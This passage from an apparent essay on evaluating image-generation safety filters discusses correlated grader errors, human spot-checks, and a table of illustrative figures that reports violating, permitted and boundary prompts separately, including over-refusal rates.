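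Models also make this mistake with ordinary scenes. Tan and colleagues found that the four models they tested were excellent at recognizing real evidence photographs but repeatedly missed sophisticated fakes. Portraits may be easier, since frontier models now outperform young adults on them. Newer models may also do better than those tested on SynCred-Bench.

The grader in a realism test judges whether other people would be fooled by a picture, which is a somewhat different task from detecting generated images. In a developer's test, the grader can already know that the system made the picture. A model that mistakes a forged notice for a real one might correctly judge that other people would too. A very good detector, like a very observant human rater, could do worse by noticing flaws that most people would miss, so the grader should have evidence about what fools ordinary viewers.

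Repeating a judgement reduces the effect of random errors, but not of errors the grader makes every time. If each of ten judgements has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a majority of at least six will be wrong only about 0.6% of the time. But if the grader misunderstands the rule in a way that affects 20% of pictures, all ten judgements of those pictures will be wrong, so the consensus will be wrong 20% of the time. Ten identical verdicts from one grader show that it is consistent, but they are weaker evidence that the verdict is right than ten people reaching it separately.

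Human judges also share errors. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, majority votes of five students caught 63.0% of the fakes, while individual students caught 60.2%. A majority vote of five independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have caught about 69%, but the shortfall could be due to chance because the test had only 100 fakes.

A shared error does the most damage when the filters have it too. For example, a grader might recognise 800 of 1,000 forbidden pictures. If the filters share its error, they might block 760 of those 800 and none of the other 200. The developer would then report that its filters caught 95% of forbidden pictures, when they caught 76%.

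Using graders from different companies should reduce the problem, but models trained on similar material may still give too much weight to the same features, such as a letterhead. People are a better check. Tan and colleagues found that people and models often caught different faults, so each partly made up for what the other missed. A developer could have people review a random sample that includes pictures on which the grader's verdicts were unanimous, since reviewing only the disputed ones would miss any error the verdicts shared.

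### Reporting boundary cases separately

A clearer report would give each kind of prompt its own row and not mark boundary cases as right or wrong. The percentages below are invented.

| Prompts | Raters who see a violation | Refused or blocked | Changed | Made as asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | At least 90% | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| Permitted | At most 10% | 4% | 8% | 88% |
| Boundary | Between 10% and 90% | 30% | 25% | 45% |

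The 3% in the first row are missed violations, and the 4% in the second are over-refusals. The "changed" column matters because a system trained on safe completions may draw a watercolour where an older one would have refused. People would have to check that the changed pictures are harmless when the prompt was violating, and whether the user lost anything important when it was permitted.

The boundary row describes the system's behaviour but doesn't grade it. If refusals there jump from 30% to 60% after an update, the developer has in effect tightened its policy, even if the written rule and the other two rows haven't changed. Running each boundary prompt several times would also help, because a 30% refusal rate could mean that the system always refuses the same 30% of prompts, or that it refuses every prompt 30% of the time.

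The report should also have separate rows for people, events and documents, and give the number of prompts in each. Otherwise good results on fake politicians could hide bad ones on receipts.

None of the published tests described here isolates realism, but matched prompts could do it with fairly little work. A developer could request the same flooded street as a photograph and as a watercolour, with no other change. If the system refuses 30% of the photographs and 2% of the watercolours, the difference is due to photorealism. Swapping the invented street for a named town would test the effect of a real place, and adding a news banner would test the effect of setting. The developer could also replace the mayor with an invented politician while keeping the photographic style and the cash. If refusals then fall almost to zero, they mainly serve to protect real people's reputations, regardless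 of how the rule treats realism.
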